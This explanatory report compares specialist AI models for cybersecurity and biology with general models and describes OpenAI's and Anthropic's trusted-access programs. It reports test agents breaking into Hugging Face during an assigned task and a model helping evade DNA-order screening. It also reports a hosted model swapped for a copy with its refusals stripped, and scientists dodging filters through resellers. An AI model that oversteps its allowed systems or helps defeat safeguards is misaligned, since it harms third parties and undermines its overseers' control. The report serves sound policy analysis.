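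The Linux comparison sets a new specialist against an older general model, so the large difference may not come from tuning alone. To isolate what the new generation contributes, Irregular compared the general modelsSol and Astra on FrontierCyber, a set of 226 challenges on real software and devices with no planted flaws. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 86 challenges and Sol solved 34. On the long, staged operations of CyScenarioBench, the average success rate was 59% for Astra and 27% for Sol. Astra also found and exploited several zero-days that Sol had missed, including one in a widely used database that would let an attacker run commands on the server. Astra's successful runs cost much less than Sol's, assuming the same price per token.

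The new generation did not improve on every measure. In Irregular's smaller exercises on evading detection, Astra scored 52% and Sol 51%. Neither model solved any of the FrontierCyber challenges that Irregular had rated most difficult, and Irregular found no successful attacks by Astra on fully hardened targets. GPT-6 Cyber also failed against such targets in OpenAI's own challenges, so tuning did not add the ability that the general model lacked.

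On ExploitGym, GPT-6 Cyber scored 48.5% and GPT-5.6-Cyber 32.1%. GPT-5.6-Cyber outscored its predecessor, GPT-5.5-Cyber, on the version of the test that OpenAI had rebuilt by August. GPT-5.5-Cyber's higher score of 39.5%, from June, was on the earlier version. ExploitBench can no longer show an advantage for any specialist because the general model now scores 100%, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*.

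### Training a specialist to stay in bounds

OpenAI also tuned GPT-6 Cyber for restraint. In July, agents in OpenAI's test environments broke into Hugging Face, an online repository of AI models and code, while working on an assigned task. OpenAI researcher Eric Wallace told reporters that GPT-6 Cyber's training included a simulation of that incident to teach the model to follow instructions about what it may and may not touch.

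OpenAI tested the result by giving the model a difficult assignment and surrounding it with other services that were easy to break into. Attacking any of those services counted as a violation. GPT-5.6-Cyber violated this rule in 5.51% of the graded runs and GPT-6 Cyber in 0.07%. When OpenAI added the safety instructions used in normal deployment, it observed no violations by GPT-6 Cyber.

A hospital that hires testers benefits from this training because the model is less likely to move from a test server into the system that holds patient records. The training offers little protection against a thief, who would decide which systems are in bounds. An attacker might prefer a model that keeps to its assigned target, since an agent that strays into other systems is more likely to be detected. GPT-6 Cyber may therefore be safer than its predecessor when approved users run it, but no less dangerous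 when anyone else does.

### Anthropic's general models

Anthropic adjusts the safeguards on its general models instead of training a specialist. Its general model Claude Mythos 5 scored 83.8% on CyberGym in June, according to Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark*. That was higher than GPT-5.5 and less than two points behind the specialist GPT-5.5-Cyber. A developer with a strong enough general model can therefore serve most defenders without training a security version.

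This approach depends on how much the general model refuses on its own. OpenAI's middle level of access, Daybreak Blue, resembles Anthropic's arrangement because it gives customers Sol without the filters, but this access gained them almost nothing for the riskiest requests. The same may not be true of Claude, because each developer decides how much restraint to train into the weights and how much to leave to the filters. With safeguards off, Mythos 5 completed nearly half of the CyScenarioBench challenges that Anthropic ran in July, so it will carry out simulated attacks. Those results do not show how it would respond to a request to attack a live system.

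A developer that relies mainly on filters has only one model to guard, but anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the filters. Training strong refusals into the general model gives somewhat better protection against misuse after a theft, but the developer then needs a second, permissive model for professionals and has to guard that too.

### Refusals without the loss of ability

The protection that trained refusals give a stolen model depends on whether a thief can remove them without damaging its abilities. An incident in November 2026 suggests that this is possible. Prime Intellect, which runs open-weight models on its servers and sells access to them, offered DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. On November 8, an attacker replaced it with an altered copy that refused almost nothing. Customers kept using the service during the 53 hours before traffic had fully returned to the original,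 according to Faisal (2026) in *Hackers Quietly Swapped a Hosted DeepSeek Model for 53 Hours*.

Prime Intellect afterwards tested the altered copy against the original. On three collections of harmful requests, the counts of refusals were:

| Safety test | Original model | Altered copy |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 198 of 240 | 0 of 240 |
| JailbreakBench | 98 of 100 | 1 of 100 |
| StrongREJECT | 304 of 313 | 2 of 313 |

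The altered copy refused 3 of 653 requests, compared with 600 for the original. Its scores did not change on GPQA Diamond, a set of advanced science questions, or on τ-bench, which tests whether an agent can use tools and follow rules. A customer who checked only the quality of the service would have had no reason to suspect anything. The attacker did not need to alter a model, because the replacement used modified weights that were already public.

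The identical scores are good evidence that a model can lose its refusals without losing general ability, but they do not settle whether this holds for security work. Neither ability test involved finding or exploiting flaws. The refusal count also does not measure the quality of the answers that replaced the refusals, which could be wrong. A thief with a private model would have to alter it or find somebody who could, and the most advanced models may be harder to alter than DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

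### Side effects of training on security data

Fine-tuning a model on security material may unintentionally weaken its safeguards. *CyberLLMInstruct* (2025) introduced a dataset of training examples that imitate malicious security content and tested language models fine-tuned on it. The best model reached 92.5% accuracy on CyberMetric, a test of security knowledge. However, fine-tuning also made the models more likely to disclose sensitive information and more vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text the model reads.

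OpenAI's specialists do not necessarily have the same weakness. The study used data made to look malicious, while OpenAI can add safety examples to its training and test for side effects before a release. GPT-6 Cyber's better record at staying within set limits shows that security training can coincide with improvement in at least one kind of safe behaviour. But the completion test covered only security requests, so it doesn't show whether GPT-5.6-Cyber also became more willing to help with other dangerous requests, such as ones about biology. A specialist with that side effect would be more dangerous if stolen, because it could also help with harm outside cybersecurity.

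### A stolen specialist compared with a stolen general model

Someone who stole a specialist's weights would get a model that, unlike the general model, complies from the first day and has additional skill. The compliance would save the thief the work of making a general model comply, but the Prime Intellect incident suggests that this work is feasible and need not reduce the model's ability much. The additional skill appears modest: a few points on some tests in June, losses as well as gains in August, and in November a lead over Astra that Irregular could see clearly only on long tasks. A general model may therefore be nearly as useful to a thief as the specialist made from it.

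A newer general model may well be more useful than an older specialist. AISI has shown what GPT-6 Astra can do against a well-secured simulated network with its cyber safeguards off, and Astra had no security tuning beyond what it received as a general model. A developer that guards its Cyber models more closely than its general models would be protecting the wrong models, or at least too few of them.

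Theft of the specialist may be more dangerous than theft of the general version. A thief without the skill or hardware to retrain a very large model could use the specialist at once but might get little from the general version. Even a thief who could retrain the general version would need time to do so, and defenders could use that time to install patches. The specialist's small lead on long tasks might also decide whether a difficult attack succeeds, even if it hardly changes an average score.

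The difference between the models is much larger for a criminal who takes over an account, because they cannot retrain the model to remove its refusals. On the requests in OpenAI's completion test, a hijacked account would get help 2% of the time from Sol without filters and 95% of the time from GPT-5.6-Cyber. Training a separate permissive model therefore increases the danger from stolen accounts much more than the danger from stolen weights.

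## Biology models for defenders and what they would give an attacker

OpenAI trained both its Cyber models and its biology specialist, GPT-Rosalind, to answer questions that the general model refuses, and all of them are only somewhat more skilled than that model. But an attacker could do less with GPT-Rosalind alone, because a working exploit is ready to use, while good advice about a virus helps only someone who has a laboratory, suitable materials and practice in handling them.

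### A version of GPT-5.5 for biologists

OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (June 3, 2026) describes how the company makes such a model. OpenAI trained the general model GPT-5.5 further on life-science data and trained it not to refuse sophisticated biology questions. The company relies on trusted access as the primary safeguard. The specialist model keeps GPT-5.5's refusals in other fields, so it still declines to help with malware or stolen passwords. It also declines malicious requests whose answers would meaningfully help someone make a biological weapon.

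That last refusal works only if the request reveals malicious intent. A weapons program's question about why an experiment failed can read exactly like a vaccine laboratory's, and OpenAI has trained the specialist to answer such questions. The system card has no biology equivalent of the completion test for security requests, so it is unclear how often GPT-Rosalind-5.5 answers where GPT-5.5 would refuse.

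OpenAI's flagship models have filters that can block a dangerous answer as it is generated, but OpenAI left these off for GPT-Rosalind-5.5. Classifiers still flag suspicious activity and specialists may review it, but the customer may already have the answer by then. Late review is more useful in biology than in cybersecurity because a laboratory may need weeks to act on advice, while an intruder can run an exploit within minutes. OpenAI could close the account during those weeks, but the customer would still have the answer.

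### Small gains, largest in laboratory work

OpenAI first tested the specialist on the work it was built for. On LifeSciBench, a set of research tasks judged by experts, GPT-Rosalind-5.5 scored 63.4% and GPT-5.5 scored 58.8%. In medicinal chemistry, which turns molecules into drugs, the specialist scored 27.5% and GPT-5.5 scored 25.1%. In long genomics analyses, the specialist scored 21.6% to GPT-5.5's 20.4% and used about 31% fewer tokens. The largest gain, from 55.8% to 63.2%, came on a test of how changes to real laboratory procedures affect the result.

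A second group of tests covered skills that could contribute to severe harm. OpenAI also ran GPT-5.5 Pro, which uses roughly ten times as much computing to answer.

| Test | What the model has to do | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 Pro | GPT-Rosalind-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtocolQA | Correct errors in well-known laboratory procedures | 37.3% | 36.7% | 36.4% |
| TroubleshootingBench | Correct errors in unpublished procedures, which takes hands-on knowledge | 44.1% | 49.6% | 53.3% |
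| Biorisk knowledge | Answer questions about obscure know-how relevant to biological threats | 78.3% | 81.7% | 81.1% |
| Virology troubleshooting | Identify causes and fixes for failed virus experiments | 53.7% | 55.3% | 51.2% |
| Protein binding | Tell which of five promising proteins really attaches to a target | 0.4% | 0.0% | 3.1% |
| DNA design | Outdo a free design program at making DNA that attaches to certain proteins | 13.8% | 16.5% | 13.6% |

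OpenAI rated the specialist High, but not Critical, in biology and chemistry under its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks. Roughly, a High model can help people with basic training create known threats, and a Critical one can help experts create new ones. OpenAI had already rated GPT-5.5 High, so the extra training did not change the specialist's level.

For the last two tests in the table, OpenAI set thresholds for concern of 50% for protein binding and 80% for DNA design. The specialist scored far below both. OpenAI chose 50% because a biological project has many steps, and one unreliable step can hold up the whole project. If ten steps each work half the time, all ten will work in about one attempt in a thousand, compared with about one in three if each step works 90% of the time. This calculation assumes that nobody repeats a failed step, but a real laboratory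 would. Better advice might therefore save an attacker time and materials even if the model giving it scored well below OpenAI's threshold.

TroubleshootingBench deserves more attention than those two tests because the specialist gained nine points on it and it measures practical knowledge that people without laboratory experience lack. However, GPT-5.5 Pro achieved more than half of that gain by using more computation, without any biology tuning.

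OpenAI did not specifically train the specialist on virology, and it scored lower than the general model, GPT-5.5, on the virology test. OpenAI says the specialist fell behind only on this test, but the company's figures also show smaller deficits on ProtocolQA and DNA design. Apart from the refusals, GPT-5.5 would have been slightly more useful to a thief interested in viruses.

General models have also improved since then. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes giving the company's general model Mythos 5.1 open-source protein-design tools and having outside laboratories test the results. Nearly half of the proteins attached to their targets, compared with a typical 10–15% in the field. The task differed from OpenAI's, so the scores are not comparable, but the result shows how much a general model can do with tools anyone can download. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and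 Biological Tools* (2026), a briefing from an industry body, warns that general agents may increasingly reproduce parts of restricted biological tools from published papers and open-source software. If they do, restricting only the specialist models would achieve little.

### Who gets access, and on what terms

OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* announced a program for defenders in May 2026. Developers of tools against epidemics can apply from any country, and OpenAI sponsors their access to GPT-Rosalind and helps them launch their products. OpenAI also opened the model to selected US government bodies and allied partners with approved work in public health or biodefence.

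The first partners do very different work. Fourth Eon Biosecurity builds software that checks orders for custom-made DNA. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory designs and tests possible medical countermeasures, such as vaccines and treatments. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory intends to use the model to help screen altered enzymes, partly to characterise emerging threats. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI) wants to speed up vaccine development.

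To use GPT-Rosalind-5.5, an organisation needs a legitimate mission, a credible use, proper oversight of its research and the ability to control who uses the model. OpenAI also runs business and compliance checks on applicants outside government. Approved customers must give access only to staff who need it, withdraw it when the need ends, and guard against dishonest insiders.

OpenAI has a separate route to its general models for ordinary biological research. *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* lists approved uses that include vaccine development, laboratory support, quality control, supervised teaching and the assessment of life-science investments. The customer must name someone to watch for insider threats and tell OpenAI within 24 hours of any suspected misuse or unauthorised access. OpenAI can suspend access without a refund. These demands are much like those for GPT-Rosalind,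 but the range of acceptable work is wider. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* describes a similar arrangement for selected institutions, which get a less restricted version of the company's services.

Anthropic again adjusts the safeguards on a single model, which it offers to the public as Fable 5.1 and to vetted users as Mythos 5.1. Its Life Sciences Verification Program, developed with the US government, loosens the biology safeguards for professionals and leaves the other safeguards in place. It is separate from the security program, whose three tiers Anthropic described in *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026). By late 2026, life scientists could apply for a newer model, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

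The public version is much more restricted than the vetted one. In its own tests, Anthropic found that Fable 5 could give a malicious actor "significant uplift", meaning help they could not find elsewhere. It therefore launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked and passed to the weaker Opus 5, according to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). An August update reduced these blocks by about 85%, mainly for health and educational questions. Virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed blocked, so professional biologists still could not use Fable 5 for much of their work.

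Outsiders have had little chance to check such judgements about Mythos 5.1. *Review of the CB risk determination*, a critique of Anthropic's risk assessment, notes that Anthropic let third parties examine a near-final version for other dangers but disclosed no independent assessment of chemical and biological risk.

### GPT-6.2 Astra with and without its safeguards

OpenAI did allow an outside assessment of its general model GPT-6.2 Astra before the release in November. SecureBio, an organisation that tests AI models for biological risk, received several versions of the same underlying model with different safeguards. One test measured whether an agent could get past the software that DNA manufacturers use to catch dangerous orders. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives the share of requests that each version refused:

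| Safeguards | Requests refused |
|---|---|
| None, neither trained refusals nor filters | 0% |
| Biology filters off, first version | 2.1% |
| Biology filters off, updated version | 100% |
| All safeguards for public release on | 100% |

The version without safeguards scored 69.8% on the task, so the refusals were masking a real ability. On SecureBio's virology test, the versions scored between about 59% and 62% on the questions they answered, compared with an expert baseline of 21.6%. The safeguards limited what users could get from the model but had little effect on its underlying knowledge, so a low score from a well-guarded model can mislead. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* notes that some newer models score below older ones because they refuse more, even as biological ability keeps rising.

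The 2.1% surprised SecureBio because earlier OpenAI models had refused every request in this test with their filters off. In some cases GPT-6.2 Astra replaced the dangerous sequence with a harmless one and then helped with the evasion, which could still teach a user something. SecureBio reported the problem on October 30, four days after getting access. On November 6 OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request.

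Members of the public would never have noticed the gap, because the filters in the release versions caught all the requests. But almost nothing would have stopped a vetted customer with the filters off, or anyone who hijacked that customer's account, from getting help with this task. SecureBio considers trained refusals an important second layer because users may trick the filters and developers may switch them off for trusted customers. GPT-Rosalind-5.5 always runs without real-time blocking, so its trained refusals are the only technical safeguard that can stop a dangerous answer before an approved user sees it.

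A stolen copy would keep the restored refusals only if OpenAI had trained them into the weights instead of adding instructions on its servers. The version without safeguards would be the most useful to a thief, since it needs no further work. OpenAI has to make such a version for testers to find out what the model can do, and must then guard it at least as well as any specialist model.

The release versions' perfect score on SecureBio's screening test also needs some caution, because the test used openly dangerous requests. *BioSecBench-Refusal*, a test of AI agents on biotechnology work, also included hazards that the user had concealed. *Evaluating calibrated refusal* (2026), which introduced the test, found that the agents refused legitimate work about as often as concealed hazards, or more often. Most refusals came from the providers' filters, before the agent began to reason about the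 task. Agents that had room to reason showed some potential to recognise more of the real threats. Better filters might therefore need to assess the whole project, as a human reviewer would, instead of reacting to a single alarming word.

### Which defensive tasks would help an attacker

Early warning is the defensive work that would help an attacker least. Public health teams model how a disease spreads and look for unusual patterns in clinic reports or sewage. An attacker might learn from this where monitoring is thin, but not how to cause an outbreak. The same is true of planning for masks, ventilation and other measures that work without drugs, which Rosalind Biodefense also supports. Teams that do only these kinds of work could probably manage with a general model and its ordinary safeguards.

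Diagnostic tests detect a feature of a pathogen, usually part of its genetic material. Their designers want features that rarely change, and they need to know which changes would make a test fail. An attacker could use that knowledge to avoid detection, though it would not help with producing or spreading the pathogen.

Vaccine design overlaps much more with an attack, sharing both knowledge of how viruses escape immunity and some practical skills. Anthropic points out that scientists making a live vaccine have to grow the pathogen it protects against. A model that helps them do this reliably could help an attacker do the same. GPT-Rosalind-5.5 improved most on TroubleshootingBench, which measures related skills.

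DNA-order screening is the closest of these tasks to cybersecurity. Many laboratories order custom DNA from manufacturers, and some manufacturers compare each order with known dangerous sequences. Fourth Eon's software is instead meant to recognise what a sequence would do, so that it can also catch new designs. Developers have to try to defeat such a screen to know whether it works, much as a software maintainer tests a repair with an exploit. A record of what gets past the screen would be useful to an attacker until the developers closed the gap. They could do that with a software update far faster than anyone could develop a vaccine, but the update would only help manufacturers that use the screen.

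### Slow defences and slow attacks

Vaccines would take months to develop even under the most ambitious plans. CEPI aims to have one against a new threat within 100 days, while Chrome users could be safe from the flaw that GPT-5.6-Cyber found as soon as their browsers installed Google's fix. After a successful biological attack, defenders would have months of damage to contain and could not reverse the deaths.

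Biology slows attackers as well. An attacker can copy a software exploit for free, use it without understanding it, and see the result within seconds. A biological attack requires materials that are hard to get, suitable equipment and skill gained through practice. An experiment may take weeks to fail, and a model cannot repeat it thousands of times overnight as it can with code. These obstacles give other people a chance to intervene, for example when a manufacturer checks an order. *Anthropic report*, a physician's commentary (Gounder, 2026), argues that DNA screening and US rules on risky research both have gaps, which make intervention less likely.

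As a result, cyber and biology models would be most useful to different people if stolen or misused. A criminal who hijacks an account with access to GPT-5.6-Cyber can do nearly as much with it as the security firm that owns the account. Someone who hijacks a GPT-Rosalind account but has no laboratory gets mostly text. The same account would be far more useful to a scientist with a laboratory, whether the scientist stole access or obtained it legitimately. A government with its own laboratories could also use stolen weights, and it might have the computing hardware to run them.

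In *How AI makes biological research more dangerous*, Bettelheim and Owens (2026) report that the Institute for Security and Technology surveyed over a hundred national security specialists. 70% believed that AI already meaningfully increases the risk that someone develops a biological weapon, or will do so within two to three years. They saw the chief danger in AI helping less skilled people and states. That is a good reason to keep strong safeguards on public models, but it is less relevant to the approved users of GPT-Rosalind, who by definition are not amateurs.

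### Working scientists behind hidden accounts

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes five cases of biological research that could have supported weapons development. All five involved working scientists. They used Claude from regions where Anthropic does not offer it, often through resellers and false identities. Anthropic does not assert that any of them intended harm, and it withheld their names, institutions and countries.

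The first case began when a filter blocked help with a grant application. The project aimed to make a mosquito-borne virus spread more easily and evade immunity, which is dual-use work known as gain-of-function research. The application named civilian researchers, but a military institute was to host the work. Anthropic traced the request to a platform that served dozens of life scientists. When Claude refused a question, the platform sent it to a competitor's model. Anthropic banned the accounts in May, but the operator returned within days.

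In the second case, a researcher spent weeks planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Anthropic's filters kept its stronger models out of the project, which left the researcher with two of its weakest, Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. Anthropic judged that these two models had provided mostly clerical help with data analysis and planning.

They did not stop the other three. A reseller's customer used Opus 5 to draft a complete grant application about viruses related to smallpox in about an hour. The filter allowed the work because its stated aim was to weaken the virus, although the same knowledge could help someone preserve or strengthen the virus's defences against the immune system. The last two researchers worked on venoms and toxins, largely for medical purposes, and one asked Claude to be vague in progress reports about which substances were involved. Anthropic had designed its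 filter to keep novices from recreating known weapons, not to block experts working on new compounds.

Anthropic concludes that programs for trusted users are the only safe way to offer such advanced biology capabilities. But checking only users' professions would have admitted most of these people, because they had real expertise, worked at real institutions and gave plausible medical reasons for their work. Anthropic banned the toxin researchers for evading its regional restrictions, not for the content of their research. A scientist with the same project in a permitted country might not have broken any rules.

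An applicant may honestly believe that its work is defensive and be wrong. The Soviet Union's biological weapons program, Biopreparat, employed thousands of researchers, and most of them thought they were doing basic or defensive work. A job in biodefence doesn't guarantee good intentions either, since the FBI attributed the 2001 anthrax letters to a scientist at a US Army biodefence laboratory. The developer needs to know who funds the research, who supervises it and where the results go, and must keep checking whether the customer's requests fit the approved project.

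Anthropic wants to retain some data and combine it with information about the account and institution, which would make such checks possible. OpenAI's contracts require the customer to do part of the work by controlling access and watching for dishonest staff. This is sensible when one employee deceives an honest institute, because colleagues can see what happens in the laboratory and OpenAI cannot. But if the institute itself has a hidden purpose, the people responsible for reporting misuse may have ordered it.

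## How trusted-access programs decide who may use a security model

Trusted-access programs are based on differential access, which means shaping who can use a model's security capabilities so that defenders gain more than attackers. The developer has to keep attackers out and also reach defenders who would not adopt the model by themselves, such as a hospital with nobody to run it.

### From open promotion to denial by default

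A developer with a fairly weak model can promote access by publishing the model or by offering it early and cheaply to defenders. With a stronger model, it can manage access by giving vetted groups abilities the public does not get. If a model would let a small criminal gang work like a state's hackers, the developer can deny access by default and make exceptions for very few defenders. It can still run the model for other organisations, for example as a testing service that returns only the results.

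A developer deciding who may use a security model starts with the model's skill. AISI's scale for cyber ability runs from 0, for no skill, to 6, for the skill of a well-resourced state. The developer should base the strictness of access on the model's highest score in any area, because a model that writes state-level exploits is dangerous even if it is poor at avoiding detection. The developer also has to account for the abilities users could add with their own tools.

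The developer sets a goal, such as removing flaws from widely used open-source software, and looks for defenders who could achieve it. The developer considers how much damage an attack on each defender would do to others, and how securely the defender could handle the model. The maker of a major operating system is a strong candidate on both counts. A small water utility may be just as important to the people it serves, but if it has two IT staff and old computers, it is a poor place to keep a powerful attack tool. A security company that already works for the utility could use the model on its behalf.

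Strict access rules can also hurt defenders. If a hostile state steals the model or builds an equivalent, defenders who were never allowed to use one will be less prepared for the attacks that follow.

### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic began near the restrictive end. In April 2026 it gave Claude Mythos Preview to the eleven outside launch partners of Project Glasswing, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to roughly 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It also promised them up to $100 million in credits for using the model.

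Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that the company then widened access in stages because it considers direct access to the model the riskiest kind. In August, Anthropic added Mythos 5 to its code-scanning service and started building the model into partners' products, leaving wider direct access until later.

On October 6, Anthropic added Mythos models to its Cyber Verification Program and replaced the program's single level with three tiers. Glasswing's members move to the highest tier. Anthropic does not require approval for everyday work such as reviewing code or fixing known flaws.

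| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Incident response, malware analysis, writing detection rules, confirming flaws | Authorised penetration tests, exploit development, building offensive tools | Authorised attacks on critical infrastructure, research into the most severe techniques |
| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
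| Evidence | Identity or business check, description of the work | The same, plus a record as a testing team or firm | The same, plus authority to test such systems and a list of tasks that Red Team Access blocks |
| Approved users | No default limit for organisations | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Login and devices | A second proof of identity besides the password | Phishing-resistant login, company accounts and devices, outbound network controls, background checks | The same, plus single sign-on and managed devices with malware protection |
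| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

An administrator submits one application for the whole organisation, with its legal name, address and registration number. Individuals show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie.

The evidence required for Red Team Access depends on the type of applicant. A company's in-house testing team must show that the company runs a serious security program, for instance with a recognised security certificate or a paid bug bounty at least a year old. The team must also name its lead, give its approximate size, confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, and show its skill through certificates, public research or a redacted report. Government teams must meet similar requirements but do not have to document a wider security program. A testing firm needs only one strong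 credential in its own name, such as a professional accreditation or a recent credit on the public CVE list for reporting a flaw.

Anthropic works with the US government to review every application for Specialized Access. Running a power grid is not enough to qualify, because most grid operators need help with defence, which they can get in the lowest tier.

An API key is a string of characters that lets a program use the model on a customer's account, and it works for anyone who copies it. Defense Access allows only API keys that expire within seven days, and from December 15, 2026 it will allow none. Customers will then need short-lived credentials and a phishing-resistant login, such as a hardware security key that does not work on a fake website. For the two higher tiers, applicants must confirm that they replace keys at least every seven days, but the settings for developers require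 them to switch keys off altogether. These instructions are not quite consistent, though the first may be meant for keys that the organisation uses elsewhere.

Anthropic keeps customers' data to look for misuse, and by default a person must be able to review what its automated systems flag. Organisations that already have an exemption for its strongest models can use the program without Anthropic keeping their data, but only for internal work. Anthropic also plans to let eligible organisations keep the data in cloud storage they control.

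In every tier, Anthropic prohibits mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks, physical damage, extortion, election interference and any request with stated malicious intent. A team with Specialized Access, for example, can look for a way into a power grid's controls but may not use the model to damage the equipment. Safeguards in other fields, such as biology, also stay in place.

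A firm needs separate approval for each service or product it provides to customers. It can apply to run a managed service, in which its own staff operate the model and customers receive only finished work that the staff have reviewed. It can also offer a product built on Defense Access that returns defensive results and gives customers no way to instruct the model. Anthropic does not yet accept products that let customers write their own requests.

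Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at any time if it sees activity that violates its policies, and serving customers without approval is grounds for removal. If an organisation that uses the developer platform exceeds its user limit, it loses access in every workspace, but only until the number of users is back within the limit.

### A small testing firm applies

Larkfield Security is a hypothetical firm that registered fourteen months ago. Five of its eight employees break into clients' networks to show them their security weaknesses. A chain of dental clinics has asked for a test in six weeks, and Larkfield wants to use Claude Mythos 5.2 to help with it.

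Larkfield already pays for a Team plan, which qualifies only for Defense Access. That tier would help the firm confirm a flaw but does not cover breaking into a network. So Larkfield opens an account on Anthropic's developer platform and applies for Red Team Access there, using an email address at its own domain.

Larkfield has no accreditation. One of its testers once received credit for finding a flaw, but the credit is in her name and Anthropic wants one in the firm's. Larkfield therefore has to take the route for smaller firms, which requires all of the following:

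- a business registration at least one year old
- public information about its testing services
- at least two testers with certificates in offensive security
- a redacted contract, test report or client reference from the past twelve months

Larkfield has all four. Had it applied three months earlier, it would have failed on the first, whatever the skill of its testers.

Larkfield has to do more work to meet the security rules. Two testers use their own laptops, so the firm buys replacements. It also pays for background checks, orders hardware keys and restricts which outside systems its machines can reach. It then attests that all these measures are in place.

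Anthropic aims to decide within two weeks but warns of delays. In the meantime, Larkfield gets Defense Access, for which it already qualifies. Suppose approval for Red Team Access arrives after three weeks. That approval covers only Larkfield's own systems, a website and an office network. To work for the dental chain, the firm must also register a managed service, explain who operates the model and what clients receive, and name the company officer who signs off. That takes about another week, which leaves two weeks before the test.

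Larkfield's administrator creates a separate workspace and adds the five testers. Administrators also count towards the limit of 75, but Larkfield is too small for this to matter. A freelancer who usually helps with large jobs cannot join, because access is restricted to members of the team named in the application.

The dental chain's contract lists the addresses that Larkfield may attack. One of them now belongs to another company. The application would not have revealed the mistake, and the model may have no evidence of it either. Larkfield has to check who owns each address before the test begins, as it would without AI.

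After the test, the chain asks for a login so that its IT manager can query the model. Larkfield has to refuse because Anthropic does not yet approve open products of this kind. If Anthropic had rejected Larkfield at the start, the firm could have applied again after seven days with better evidence.

### OpenAI's Daybreak Blue and Red

OpenAI presented its program from the start as a way to reach many defenders. *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026), published nine days after Glasswing's launch, argues that advanced security abilities should reach defenders broadly, with access expanding as trust and safeguards grow. The current version of the program is called Daybreak. It has a lower tier, Blue, for most defensive work and a higher tier, Red, for advanced testing and research.

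Individuals over 18 can apply for Blue. Red is open only to organisations, although OpenAI mentions that some individuals have it as an exception. According to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*, a company's administrator submits a form, and Persona, an identity-checking company, verifies the business. OpenAI then judges whether the applicant is suitable by weighing the risk, the intended use and the applicant's ability to strengthen security outside its own organisation. A commercial contract does not guarantee approval.

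Approval takes effect only after an administrator turns on Daybreak for particular people or projects. In OpenAI's coding tool, users who sign in through ChatGPT also have to turn it on themselves. OpenAI suggests that customers test the setup by asking the model for a local demonstration of the React flaw that OpenAI used in May to show how its access levels differ. If the model refuses, the customer may have made a mistake in the settings.

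OpenAI also relies on monitoring, limits on approved uses and legal attestations. Customers agree to a policy that forbids work that is malicious or goes beyond what they have permission to do. Individuals need hardware security keys, and companies must enforce single sign-on wherever they use Red. OpenAI strongly encourages customers of its coding tool to use a mode that reviews actions requiring special permissions and can block destructive ones. According to OpenAI's *Daybreak Red*, customers cannot fine-tune the specialist through OpenAI's service, so they cannot use that service to train away its remaining refusals.

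A company with Red still needs separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber. By default, OpenAI accepts requests to this model from the company's software only if they come from internet addresses on an agreed list. A thief who copies an access key cannot use it from an address that isn't on the list, but one who has taken over a computer inside the company may still get through. Customers whose requests OpenAI does not store must also usually set up what it calls Private Safety Processing, presumably so that some safety checks still run on those requests.

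Daybreak is for a company's own security work. Firms that serve clients have a separate partner program, which OpenAI's *putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* describes as covering security products, managed services and work with customers. The onboarding guide gives much more detail on gaining access than on losing it, and does not list the conduct that would lead to removal.

### Which program is wider?

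By late 2026, OpenAI's lower tier no longer loosened the safeguards on its strongest general models.

| OpenAI model | With Daybreak Blue | With Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra | Normal safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Normal safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | No access | Fewer refusals |
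| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | Fewer refusals, after separate approval |

An independent researcher can use GPT-6.2 Astra only with the standard safeguards. The same researcher can apply for Anthropic's Defense Access to use Claude Mythos 5.2, a newer model than any in Glasswing's first release, with safeguards loosened for defensive work. On this measure, Anthropic now offers individuals more than OpenAI does, although Anthropic started with a few dozen organisations and OpenAI set out to reach defenders broadly.

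The comparison is limited because "normal safeguards" may block different things at each company. Anthropic's Defense Access also excludes exploit development, so neither company gives individuals the full abilities of its strongest model. Still, both have similar arrangements, with a broad lower tier for defence and a small upper tier for attack. They differ mainly on how strong the lower tier's model should be.

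Google runs its own program for vetted defenders. It also sells Claude through its cloud service, as Microsoft and Amazon do, but Anthropic decides which of those customers get looser safeguards. Customers who want them must link their cloud account to Anthropic's portal and apply there. Amazon's main service for AI models cannot yet pass flagged requests to a human reviewer, so only organisations exempt from data retention can use Anthropic's program through it.

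### What the checks can establish

By checking a photo ID against a live selfie, a developer can establish that an applicant is probably the person named on the ID, but it cannot learn what the applicant intends to do. The check is useful even if the applicant is dishonest, because the developer knows whom it has banned and can give investigators a name.

A business registration proves that a company exists. An email address at the company's domain suggests that the applicant works there, but someone who has broken into the mailbox can use it too. Anthropic requires small testing firms to be at least a year old, which makes a hastily created front company less useful, but a patient criminal group could wait a year before applying.

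Evidence of past work is harder to fake, particularly when Anthropic can check it in a public register. Anthropic prefers links to such registers over screenshots and LinkedIn profiles. But a certificate in offensive security shows that someone knows how to attack systems, as a skilled criminal also would. A clean background check shows only that the searched records contain nothing against the person.

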